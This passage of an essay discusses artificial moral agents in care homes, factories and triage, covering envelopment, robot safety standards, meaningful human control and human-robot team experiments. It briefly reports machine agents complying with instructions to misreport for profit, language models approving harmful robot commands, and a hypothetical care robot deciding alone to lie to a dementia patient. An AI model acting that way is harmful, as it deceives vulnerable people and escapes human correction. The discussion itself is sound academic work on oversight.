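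In a care home, the equivalent of the profit dial might be a setting for how readily the robots call a doctor at night. A manager who would never tell a nurse to ignore confused patients might turn this setting down to save money without asking how the robots achieved the savings. A manager has to give fewer explicit instructions to a robot that works out more for itself.

Defenders of AMAs could cite the same experiments, because the human agents often prevented the cheating by refusing, which is what defenders want a moral robot to do. Köbis and colleagues got the models to refuse more often, most effectively by adding a flat ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked much less well on three of the four models. Someone would therefore have to anticipate each kind of cheating, which is hard when a robot works in an open setting.

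The experiments tested machines that act for people rather than advise them. A person with an adviser still makes the report herself. Of the participants who made their own reports, 95% were honest, but they had no adviser, and a machine that recommended cheating might have changed their minds.

### Learning from what a robot says

Robots can also affect people's moral views through conversation. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied what happens when a robot asks someone to clarify an order. A robot told to fetch the cup might reasonably ask which cup. But if a robot told to punch Sean asks which Sean, it seems willing to punch one of them. Even a robot with a rule against hurting anyone could give this impression, because software at the time usually asked for clarification as soon as it detected an ambiguity, before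 checking whether the order was acceptable.

To test the effect, Jackson and Williams showed online participants a short video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers, one of them running an experiment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Most thought it clearly wrong. Next, half watched a man ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched him ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both versions, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

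Among the 58 people whose answers counted, those who had heard about knocking over a computer found it more permissible than before. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, which is a large effect. The data were about 310 times more probable if the two videos had different effects than if they had the same effect. These participants also became more likely to think that the robot would consider the act permissible.

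The robot's question may not have caused the change. The man's request came first, and viewers may have assumed he had a good reason for it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this. Another group who saw the request but no reply would have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers also measured only what people said straight after a ten-second video, so they don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people do.

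If the effect is real, it doesn't require any moral autonomy, since Pepper only asked a question and never touched a computer. An adviser that talks to nurses all day might have more influence than a robot that silently makes its own decisions. Suppose a visiting son asks a care robot to give his mother a sleeping pill early so that she will be less trouble, and the robot asks whether he means the white one or the blue one. He may leave thinking that this is normal in the home, even if the robot would have refused.

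Better moral reasoning could reduce this problem if the robot used it before speaking. Jackson and Williams plan to test replies such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", as well as refusals and rebukes. They hope a tactful reply might strengthen the norm. But a robot that can strengthen norms can also spread its maker's opinions, and a son might not bother to argue with it as he would with a nurse.

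### Seeming to care

Calling a robot "moral" could mislead people about what it is. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, borrowing from Noel Sharkey, call the word a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human ideas that don't apply to the computer. A lonely patient who hears that her robot is moral may infer that it cares about her, and she would then be fond of something that had no feelings for her. The robot's makers might welcome this mistake, since it could increase sales.

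Misselhorn, who accepts that some machines are moral agents in a limited sense, agrees that so far they feel neither compassion nor guilt. She also thinks they can imitate social relationships well enough to disrupt real ones. A robot could therefore be "moral" in her sense and still mislead a patient who understood the word in its ordinary sense.

Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot that pretends to have feelings need not deceive anyone harmfully, any more than an actor does. They see no moral problem if people know "at some level" that it is a pretence. But a theatre audience knows when the play is over, whereas a care robot may keep up its performance every day for years. A woman who knows that it has no feelings might still confide in it instead of ringing her daughter, and the daughter might visit less because her mother seems to have company. Telling them that the robot has no feelings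 wouldn't help, because they already know.

Formosa and Ryan accept that the reply also doesn't work for young children, who can't reliably tell pretence from reality. The fear is that children will form unhealthy attachments to robots and find it harder to bond with people. Formosa and Ryan recommend that parents supervise children or limit their use of AMAs. This advice is reasonable for a toy, but less so for a robot that parents bought because they were too busy to be with their children.

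Dementia is an even harder case, because a child will eventually learn what the robot is, while a woman with dementia may understand it in the morning and forget by the afternoon. Staff could correct her every time, but this might upset her, and the robot's company may be one of the few things that calm her. It seems cruel to always insist on the truth, but it would be worse to use her affection for the robot as an excuse to leave her alone with it. Her family and carers could let the mistake pass when it comforts her, as long as they keep visiting and nobody uses her trust in the robot to sell her something.

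All these people could make the same mistake about a machine that only gives advice, especially one that says it is worried about them. Manufacturers could avoid some of the confusion by describing what a robot does, for example that it checks that a patient consents before it calls her family.

Full autonomy matters more when the robot itself must decide whether to lie. Suppose a woman with dementia will take her heart drug only if she believes that her late husband wants her to. A machine that only advised could suggest this lie to a nurse, who might refuse, or might tell it and explain her decision to the woman's daughter the next day. A fully autonomous AMA would decide alone, and the patient could neither detect the lie nor remember it.

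## Safe machines and restricted settings as an alternative

Several critics think that people should avoid these problems by not handing moral decisions to robots. Engineers would make robots safe, as they do when they put sensors in lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, and hospitals and care homes would keep robots out of jobs that need moral judgement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins explicitly deny that ethics is only about safety, but they want people, not machines, to deal with the rest of it.

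### Keeping robots out of moral decisions

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) reviewed attempts to build ethical robots and found that they worked only in narrow settings. She considered whether engineers should keep trying to give robots some moral ability or people should stop putting robots in situations that require it. She saw some value in both options, since trying to program ethics may teach us about it, but thought limiting the use of robots was more responsible.

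Sharkey thinks moral judgement is needed in ambiguous situations, where there is no single correct answer and the decision-maker has to understand the people involved. A cash machine doesn't need it, because there is no doubt about how much money it should pay out. An autopilot doesn't need it to land a plane, because it only has to understand its physical surroundings. But a robot teacher would need it to decide which behaviour to punish, and a robot barman to decide who has had enough to drink. Sharkey argued that robots in 2017 couldn't understand such situations and were unlikely to soon, though she admitted that nobody could prove this.

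Wendell Wallach suggested that engineers could discover what artificial moral agents lack by building and testing them. Sharkey replied that developers are more interested in showing what their robots can do than what they can't. She also thought some tests were unnecessary, since nobody has to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to find out that it harms them.

Sharkey would describe many "ethical" robots in plainer terms. She thinks Winfield's rescuing robots deal with safety and the Andersons' system with patient reminders. She is right about the rescuing robots, but the Andersons' robot also decides when to report a patient. When a competent woman refuses her medicine, the right response is unclear and depends on understanding her, so by Sharkey's test this decision requires moral judgement. To follow Sharkey's proposal consistently, a care home would let the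 robot remind the woman but leave a person to decide whether to report her.

Sharkey's view of what robots can understand is now partly out of date. Language models can give moral advice that many readers prefer to an expert's, although some models have also approved harmful commands when researchers tested them as robot controllers. Her argument will weaken if robots improve, and it would not apply to a robot that judged refusals as well as the best nurse.

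### Envelopment

In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), Van Wynsberghe's co-author Scott Robbins makes an argument that depends less on how clever robots are. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "envelopment" to mean building surroundings that let a simple machine do its job.

Floridi's example is a dishwasher, which works well because it washes dishes inside a closed box. A humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would often face situations its designers hadn't expected. It might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush, mistake a tablet computer for a plate or hit somebody walking past. Its task would also be vague, since its owner might expect it to collect dirty cups from the bedrooms or sweep up broken glass.

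Floridi used envelopment to explain when robots succeed. Robbins argues that it also determines when people should accept them. To build an envelope, people need to know five things about a machine: its training data, its possible inputs, its function, its possible outputs and the boundaries within which it works. They don't need to know how it reaches its decisions. For example, a doctor can use a program that detects cancerous moles but gives no explanation for its results, as long as she knows that it takes only pictures of moles, that it outputs only "malignant" or "not malignant", and that its training pictures included skin like her patient's.

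Unlimited inputs are acceptable if the outputs are harmless. Someone could feed AlphaGo live video from security cameras all over the world, and it would still only output legal Go moves. A driverless car also has almost unlimited inputs, but its outputs can kill people. Robbins concludes that when people can't foresee a machine's inputs, they must make sure its outputs can do no harm.

A care home could apply this to the robot that brings medicine. Although the home can't control what the woman says, it can restrict the robot to reminding her twice and then messaging the nurse on duty. The robot then can't lie to her or treat her refusal as final. The message still tells the nurse something the woman may have wanted to keep private, but the home can discuss that with her before switching the robot on.

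A machine can be enveloped and still have a bad purpose or do its job badly. Robbins accepts that it would be wrong to use a machine designed to create a superbug, even if people knew all five facts about it.

### Sharing a workspace safely

Unlike a dishwasher, which has a door to keep people out, a robot that works beside people needs an envelope that moves with it. The main guidance is ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It covers four methods: stopping the robot when a person enters its space, letting a worker guide it by hand, making it slow down and keep its distance, and limiting the force with which it can touch people. In 2025, ISO incorporated this guidance into a revision of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots.

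The method of slowing down and keeping a distance is called speed-and-separation monitoring. The *protective separation distance* is the shortest distance that the system allows between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Engineers calculate it as

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

where Sₕ is how far the person could travel before the robot stops, Sᵣ is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C allows for the distance someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them, and Z allows for uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

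Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres while the system reacts and 0.15 metres while it brakes steadily. If C and Z are 0.10 metres each, the distance is

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.09 m

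The arm must therefore start to brake before the person gets closer than 1.09 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.69 metres, so a slower robot can work closer to people.

While the robot is running, the system compares a measured distance with a limit, which involves no moral reasoning. It would stop equally quickly for anyone, whoever they are. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that separate observer systems in the workplace do the measuring, so the robot doesn't have to.

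But by then designers have already made value choices, such as how fast to assume people will move. According to CSA Group's summary of *ISO 13855:2010*, this standard on positioning safeguards covers walking and arm movements but not running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.60 metres before the arm stopped, which would increase the required distance to 2.05 metres. A factory manager can tell workers not to run, but that kind of instruction won't prevent falls in a care home.

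A robot that lifts patients has to touch them, so its designers must limit its force rather than keep it at a distance. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes data in the specification that help designers choose limits to avoid pain or discomfort. The specification also distinguishes contact that clamps part of someone's body from contact that lets them pull away, according to extracts published by Certifico. Aiming to prevent pain rather than only injury is a value choice, because a stricter limit protects people better but may make the robot slower. Designers also have to choose whose pain to consider, since a push that a healthy worker hardly notices might bruise a 90-year-old woman.

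People have to decide which dangers need a safeguard before they can test one. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol for factories and warehouses, requires users to complete a risk assessment before they test whether a robot keeps its distance. After the tests, somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires this judgement for high-risk systems without fully settling the principles behind it. Safe machines therefore still involve moral choices, but people can discuss them beforehand.

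### Three tests of the proposal

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe machines and moral ones a false dichotomy. Their three cases are a good test of the proposal: harm through inaction, conflicts between one person's safety and another's, and conflicts between safety and another value.

Factory safety methods often treat stopping as the safe response, but inaction can also cause harm. If a care home resident collapses in a corridor, a robot that has to stay 1.09 metres away can't help her up. The home can partly solve this by giving the robot another function, for example calling a nurse whenever it detects a fall, which doesn't require it to weigh anything. Keith Miller and colleagues made a similar point about Winfield's rescuing robots, arguing that a more capable robot would save more people but a more ethical one wouldn't. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a very capable robot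 will sometimes be unable to save everyone. This is true, but the difficulty in those cases is choosing whom to save rather than deciding whether to act.

Making a robotic triage nurse more capable doesn't determine whom it should treat when medicine runs short. A hospital could choose a rule in advance, such as treating the most urgent cases first and equally urgent ones in order of arrival. Software could easily apply this rule, but somebody still has to judge which cases are most urgent.

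Robbins discusses a robot that would look at incoming patients, talk to them and decide their places in the queue. He thinks its possible inputs are too varied for anyone to predict how it might harm people. He accepts that it might do less harm than human nurses, but says it would be nearly impossible to show this, especially before anyone used it. This is too pessimistic, because a hospital could test the robot's rankings alongside its nurses' decisions, as a care home could with the medicine robot. The hospital could also use a narrower machine that only sorts the list, using scores a nurse enters after assessing each patient. The nurse would still make the judgement that requires an understanding of people.

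Formosa and Ryan want a robot that can weigh harm against autonomy when a woman refuses her medicine, as the Andersons' EthEl does. But the woman and her doctor can weigh these themselves in advance. They might agree that the robot will ignore a missed vitamin but tell a nurse within an hour about a missed heart drug. This respects her autonomy better than letting the robot judge each refusal, because she helped to make the rule. The rule could still fail if she changed her mind or became confused, so she needs a way to change it and a nurse who will come and see her.

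### When there is no time to ask

Even in these cases, Formosa and Ryan want a robot to decide only if asking a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. "Impossible" and "too slow" limit what robots may decide, but "too inefficient" could cover almost any decision. A care home could call it inefficient to ask a nurse about any refusal, since her time costs money.

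Efficiency is a better reason when delay would harm people. Suppose 40 injured people reach a hospital after a train crash, and its only triage nurse needs three minutes to assess each of them. The last person would wait nearly two hours. A robot that quickly produced a rough ranking by urgency could save lives. But the nurse could start with the people it ranked as most urgent and correct its mistakes as she went, so the robot wouldn't need to make the final decisions.

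Nobody could correct a self-driving car in an emergency. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels about 14 metres every second, so if a child runs out 20 metres ahead, neither a passenger nor a remote operator has time to tell it what to do. But the car doesn't need to make a moral choice here, because better sensors and quicker braking are enough to avoid hitting the child. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 17 metres. A human driver who took a second to react would need about 28 metres at the same braking rate and would hit the child.

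If a child runs out 10 metres ahead of a self-driving car that is going too fast to stop in time, the car might have to choose between hitting her and swerving into someone else. At 30 kilometres per hour it could stop in about 7 metres, so a lower speed limit near schools would prevent this dilemma without any moral reasoning by the car.

A speed limit is a mild form of envelopment. Robbins describes a full envelope, in which road signs send signals to the cars, and pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers stay off the road. Formosa and Ryan reply that dilemmas could occur even there, for example when a car breaks down in front of another or an animal gets through the barrier. They are right, but if such dilemmas are very rare, a car that can reason about them has little advantage over one that simply brakes.

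### Who decides when people fix the rule in advance?

People could also choose a rule for the emergencies that remain, such as braking as hard as possible and staying in the lane. The designers would then make the decision in advance, even though the car may seem to make it in the half second before a crash. They would know what the car will do and accept that it might hit five people in its lane when it could have swerved and hit one. The car is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it doesn't represent anybody's welfare. Van Lier and colleagues would call it automated in this respect, because its rule specifies what it will do.

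Formosa and Ryan's car that swerves towards the fewest pedestrians is harder to classify. It applies an explicit moral principle, but its designers know what it will do once it has counted the people in each lane, so they have arguably made the moral decision themselves. Designers decide less in advance when they give a machine a vague goal, such as "minimise harm", than when they specify an action for each situation. A car with that goal would have to estimate how badly each person might be hurt, and perhaps compare several broken legs with a small risk of death.

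A short rule can still leave a difficult judgement to the robot. For example, a robot told to call the nurse if the patient is confused has to distinguish confusion from stubbornness. A care home that wants people to make the moral decisions should base such rules on something a machine can detect without interpreting anyone's behaviour, such as a dose still in the tray after an hour.

Sharkey might object that people make the decision in all these cases. She endorses Deborah Johnson's view that the people who design and lay a landmine are responsible for what it does. Johnson thinks this would hold even for a sophisticated mine that assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have developed its rules. But people can be responsible for a decision they didn't make. If every machine merely carried out its designers' decisions, a fully autonomous artificial moral agent would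 too, and Sharkey would have no reason to worry about robots making moral decisions.

### What restriction costs

Restricting robots in any way also means losing some of their benefits. Formosa and Ryan argue that if self-driving cars could operate only in special zones, people outside those zones would still be exposed to more dangerous human drivers.

Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars would halve that number if they could drive everywhere, saving 500 lives. If they could drive only in zones where 200 of these deaths occur, and prevented 95% of those, they would save 190 lives a year, 310 fewer. But if unrestricted cars turned out to be no safer than human drivers, they would save nobody, and restricting them to the zones would be the better policy.

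Robbins rejects this kind of comparison. He thinks it would be unethical to use a machine if its envelope is too difficult to build. He writes that "no utilitarian calculus" can change the disturbing idea that a car may hit a pedestrian for unknown reasons. But being killed by a driver who fell asleep is also disturbing, and an explanation of the crash doesn't help the victim. Robbins has a better case when nobody knows whether the machine is safer than a person, because people then can't be sure that rejecting it gives up any benefit. He also points out that many useful systems already have envelopes, including programs that analyse X-rays, filter spam and detect fraud.

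The medicine robot would lose less from being restricted. It could still bring the pills, remind the woman and notice a missed dose. If each of 40 residents missed one dose a week, and a nurse spent ten minutes on each, that would take less than seven hours of nursing time a week. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on having a person decide, though it would be harder to arrange in a home with no nurse at night.

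Restrictions can also burden the people around the robot. If a robot needs 1.09 metres of clear space in a corridor, it will keep stopping or residents with walking frames will have to wait for it to pass. Van Lier and colleagues therefore recommend reshaping a workplace around a robot only if the job is valuable there and the robot is the preferred option. Otherwise the change may create extra work, restrict staff and make the building less accessible. If a home lacks staff but the robot isn't good enough, they would rather improve the robot than adapt the home to it.

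They also suggest relaxing the restrictions gradually. Organisations such as hospitals would try the robots first, with several people overseeing them, and stop any behaviour that proved harmful or inconvenient. The results would determine what the robots could learn to do in private homes. This would recover some of the lost benefits, but a robot that behaves well on a busy ward may not do so when it is alone with one patient all night.

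## Moral decisions in human-robot teams

A hospital that tries out a robot on a busy ward will usually have it work alongside a person. Suppose a carer and a robot are lifting an elderly woman out of bed when she cries out. The robot could lower her, hold her still or carry on to the chair. The carer knows that she always cries out at this point because she is afraid of falling, and that it is kindest to finish quickly. If the robot decides by itself to lower her, it will be working against the carer, who is still trying to move her to the chair.

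### The argument from collaboration

Cases like this suggest an argument against full moral autonomy that doesn't apply to a robot working alone:

1. Partners in a shared task need to predict and correct each other.
2. The person often knows things about the situation that the robot doesn't.
3. The person must be able to answer for what they do together.
4. A robot whose moral decisions nobody can correct at the time makes all of this harder.
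5. Therefore, a robot that works with people should not have full moral autonomy.

People can predict what a partner will do without controlling her. Two nurses who make their own decisions can still lift a patient smoothly, because they learned the same routine and tell each other what they are about to do. A robot that announced it was about to lower the patient might be easier to work with than one that waited silently for permission.

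Correction is harder to do without. If one nurse starts to lower the patient, the other can tell her not to, and she will usually listen. But correction should work in both directions. If the carer hasn't fastened the sling, the robot should refuse to lift, however firmly she tells it to. The need for correction is therefore a better reason to let each partner stop the other than to let the person decide everything.

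The claim about knowledge is true of many teams but not all. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that traces a team's advantage to differences in what its members know and can do. A carer who has known the woman for years knows a lot about her. An agency nurse on her first shift may have less information than the robot, which has lifted the woman every morning for three months and recorded that her blood pressure drops when she stands. This is a reason for the team to share information, but it doesn't settle who should decide once they have shared it.

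Finally, the person must be able to answer for the result. *Where Are We At?* (Callari, Oostveen and colleagues, 2023), a review of ethics in human-robot collaboration, cites the philosopher Angela Smith's view that a responsible agent is someone whom others can sensibly ask to "answer for" her attitudes and conduct. The woman's daughter will ask the carer what happened, because the carer was in the room. If the robot made the decision, the carer can describe it but can't defend it as her own.

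However, people can answer for decisions they didn't make at the time. A senior nurse answers for staff who follow her protocol, and a carer might answer for a robot that followed instructions she gave it and understood. The argument from collaboration therefore counts against a robot that nobody on the team can influence, but it doesn't show how much influence people need or when they need it.

### Pace, monitoring and the division of work

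Most of the moral questions that arise in working beside a collaborative robot are less dramatic, such as how fast it should run. A factory robot that hands a worker a part every 30 seconds delivers 960 parts in an eight-hour shift. If a manager shortens the interval to 27 seconds, the worker has about 107 more parts to fit. Callari and colleagues report that working with such robots may cause anxiety and burnout, and that the ethical questions facing factory workers remain under-explored.

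The sensors that stop a robot from hitting a worker can also record how fast she works. Her employer could use these data to see that she needs a rest or to help dismiss her. Callari and colleagues expect the data to reach middle and senior managers, and want clearer rules about consent and about what managers may use the data for.

Robots also change what work is left for people. Callari and colleagues ask whether everyone in a future factory will have to do creative work to stay employed, even though some people are comfortable with routine. In a care home, a robot that did all the easy lifts would leave carers with the patients who scream or hit out. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, cite an earlier finding that people would rather have a machine assign tasks than do it themselves or jointly, but suspect this might change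 when the tasks involve moral decisions.

A manager can answer these questions when setting up the robot, so none of them requires a robot that reasons about morality. But a robot that slowed down for one tired worker and gave the extra parts to another would be deciding what each owed the team. If it were fully autonomous, neither worker could get anyone to change the decision during the shift.

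### Meaningful human control

Many writers want people to keep *meaningful human control* over such machines. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, discuss two proposals. One, from a NATO research group, requires that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. A supervisor lacks this kind of control if they have only half a second to react or don't know what the robot will do.

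The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designed the system or works with it has a proper moral understanding of what it does. The lifting robot satisfies tracking if the carer's reason for finishing quickly affects what the robot does. It satisfies tracing if the carer or one of the robot's designers understands when it will stop and how stopping could affect the patient.

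Neither proposal requires a person to approve every decision. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a team could be under meaningful human control even if only the machines acted, as long as the results fit the relevant guidelines and people's values, and people feel in control because they instructed the machines beforehand. On this view, even a fully autonomous AMA could meet that standard.

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) also accept indirect control, but only if the person can prevent violations of moral standards and accepts full responsibility for the team's decisions. This standard is much harder for a fully autonomous AMA to meet, because instructions given in advance won't prevent a violation that nobody foresaw.

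### Three ways to share the decisions

*Team design patterns* are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide tasks and decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues compare three, which they call data-driven decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy.

| Pattern | Who makes the moral decisions | What the machine must know about morality | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
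| Advice | The person | Nothing explicit | The advice sways her without her noticing, and she has as much work as before |
| Divided cases | The person, while the machine makes the other decisions | Enough to recognise a moral decision | She has no time to check the cases it keeps |
| Prior instruction | The machine, using values she gave it | Enough to resolve a moral decision | She can't follow its decisions or stop them |

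With prior instruction, a person watches the machine and can change its values before the next task. In van der Waa and colleagues' version, the person can't overrule the machine during the task. They suggest this pattern for missile defence, where people are too slow, and for underground rescue, where communication may fail. It comes close to full moral autonomy because nobody approves or corrects the decisions as they happen.

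### Seven health workers in a simulated pandemic

Van der Waa and colleagues tested these patterns with seven people in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each played a doctor in a computer simulation of a pandemic and sent patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

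Each participant first triaged 16 patients alone. They then did one round in which a program advised them, one in which a program divided the patients between itself and them, and one in which a program made all the decisions. The programs also offered explanations, such as which facts about the patient had counted most. The participants thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires after each round and discussed their answers in interviews. One participant missed the round with divided cases because of a technical fault.

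The participants felt most in control with the advisory program. The paper's counts of their preferences vary, but in one ranking five put advice first and six put prior instruction last. When the program divided the cases, most found it hard to keep track, because each bed it filled was one they could no longer use. They all valued being able to take a patient back. When the program decided everything, all of them were uncomfortable and none felt responsible for its decisions. Some thought it had followed the values they gave it, but this didn't make them feel in control.

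The programs' explanations had little effect, because the participants rarely had time to read them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Afterwards, all the participants said that explanations were useful.

The health workers' feeling of control could also be misleading. The advisory program's recommendations came from ten non-experts, whom the researchers had asked to assign care as if beds were unlimited. Many health workers assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do, so when it differed from their decision, they took this as a sign to change it. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The health workers made every decision themselves and were happy with the arrangement, but they sometimes deferred to people who knew less than they did.

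The participants' discomfort with prior instruction may have been partly due to the crude method of instructing the program. The program gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for age, profession, gender and family situation, depending on the participant's answers to a questionnaire. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 went to a ward.

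Suppose a participant gave priority to people under 60, health workers, women and parents. A 40-year-old nurse and mother with average symptoms would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired accountant with severe symptoms, a man without children, would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to a ward. Few doctors who answered the questionnaire would have intended this result.

Seven people are too few to show how health workers in general would react. Everyone also went through the programs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The researchers studied what participants thought of each pattern, not whether it led to better triage.

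### Recognising a sensitive case

Dividing moral decisions between a person and a machine looks like a good compromise. In *dynamic allocation*, the machine makes the routine decisions, passes the morally sensitive ones to a person and lets her change how they are divided. This reduces her workload and gives her more time for the patients who need her judgement. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that such a machine needs a less sophisticated grasp of morality than one that resolves dilemmas, since it only has to detect them.

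But deciding that a case isn't sensitive is itself a moral judgement, and the machine makes it before anyone else is involved. Van der Waa and colleagues' program passed patients to the participant when they had the same score and there was only one bed. Suppose that two severely ill patients, who differ only in that one has children, need the last intensive care bed. If the participant had given priority to parents, the patients would score 3.25 and 2.75. Because this isn't a tie, the program would not treat it as a dilemma, although many doctors would consider it the hardest decision of the day.

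Engineers could make the program more cautious. Van den Bosch and colleagues' version also hands a case to a person when the scores differ by up to half a point. But the more cases a machine hands over, the less time it saves, and each of those patients has to wait for a person. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a machine's failure to act also has a moral dimension, so the machine is still involved in the moral decision when it hands over a case.

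The person can't easily correct the machine's sorting either. A nurse will notice if a robot bothers her about a missed vitamin, but she may never hear about a patient who said in a flat voice that she was fine without her heart drug if the robot classed this as an ordinary refusal.

Verhagen and colleagues took a more careful approach to sensitivity. Firefighters in Rotterdam told them which features of a fire mattered most. The researchers then asked 54 people to rate the moral sensitivity of decisions in various fires, and fitted equations to the answers. For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue someone, the equation is

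M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where M is the sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6 and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

The respondents also rated how comfortable they would be with a machine making each decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore built one robot that handed over decisions with a sensitivity above 3.5 and a more autonomous one that handed over only those above 5.0.

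For a victim far from the source of the fire, the equation gives these results:

| Time before collapse | Temperature | Sensitivity | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | Below threshold | 1.06 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 minutes | Above threshold | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 minutes | Above threshold | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

This method makes the robot's judgement visible, so the fire service can argue about the numbers. But it measures what people find sensitive on average, so it could give a low score to something that matters enormously to a few of them. It also can't account for anything outside the equation, such as a trapped woman shouting to the firefighters to leave her and find her son.

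### Seventy-two people and two firefighting robots

Verhagen and colleagues then asked 72 people to work with both robots in a computer simulation. Most were under 35 and had a university degree. In each task, the participant and one of the robots had up to 15 minutes to search 14 offices and rescue the victims. They had to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire before evacuating an injured person. The participant could take over any decision from the robot or assign a decision to it.

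The researchers also split the participants into three groups. For each decision, one group saw only the basic facts and the sensitivity score. Another also saw how much each feature contributed to the score, and the third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People placed more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, rating it an average of 5.81 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.44 for the more autonomous one. They also agreed more with how it divided the decisions. Their trust in the two robots' competence didn't differ reliably. Verhagen and colleagues also calculated a score for meaningful human control, which averaged 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one.

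The difference in control was statistically significant, but part of it follows from how the researchers defined the score. They used the lowest of five measures, which included how well people understood the robot and whether they intervened when they should. A person who never intervened would score perfectly on the intervention measure with the less autonomous robot, because it handed over every decision above 3.5. With the more autonomous robot, she would lose marks each time she let it make a decision between 4.2 and 5.0. The intervention measure determined the final score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot but only 1% with the other.

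Participants were also much less aware of the robots' autonomy than these ratings suggest. The less autonomous robot gave them 71% of the decisions and the more autonomous one gave them 19%, but only 38 of the 72 noticed a difference. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

Showing people the possible consequences made them take over more decisions, especially sensitive ones from the more autonomous robot, but didn't raise their trust or the control score. This matters for designers because people may pay more attention to a robot partner that lists what could go wrong than to one that explains its calculations.

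In the experiment, neither the robot's autonomy nor its explanations detectably affected how many victims the teams rescued. The researchers had deliberately made the task achievable, and most teams saved everyone, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The results therefore don't show that people made better decisions than the robots, and people may want to make sensitive decisions whether or not they are good at them.

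### Measuring control

Van den Bosch and colleagues compared outcomes more directly in another triage simulation in February 2021. They recruited 21 people with no medical background and gave them simplified versions of the Dutch ethical guidelines, three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each participant triaged 16 patients alone, then did further rounds with a program that advised them, divided the cases with them or followed their instructions. This time the order of the rounds with the program was random.

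The researchers divided meaningful human control into three parts. They measured *subjective control* by asking people how much control they felt and how content they were with particular decisions. They measured *normative control* by how often the team followed the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had judged beforehand which decisions complied. *Moral control* meant that the team acted on the participant's values about patients' age, gender, profession and family situation, which the researchers had asked about earlier.

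Participants reported similar levels of control in every round, unlike the health workers in the earlier study. But when the program decided everything, they found the task less engaging and felt less moral burden.

The teams followed the guidelines in 54% of decisions overall. They did best with divided cases, next best with advice, and worst when the person worked alone. The program alone was not significantly better than the person alone. More patients also survived with advice or divided cases than when the program decided everything. These results are the best evidence in these experiments that sharing decisions can improve them, not just make people feel better about them.

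It has several weaknesses. Everyone worked alone first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice. The expert also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left. A participant might sensibly have sent a severely ill but fit patient to a ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, but this would have counted against the team. Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves call compliance weak evidence of control, since a team can follow the guidelines by accident.

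The program was also a poor representative of autonomous machines, since a better one might have done better without any help. In the researchers' own example, a participant prefers to give scarce care to people who are older, female, married or health workers. The program then gives an unfit, young, single male librarian with moderate symptoms a score of 1.2 and so sends him home, although his symptoms alone would have qualified him for a ward bed.

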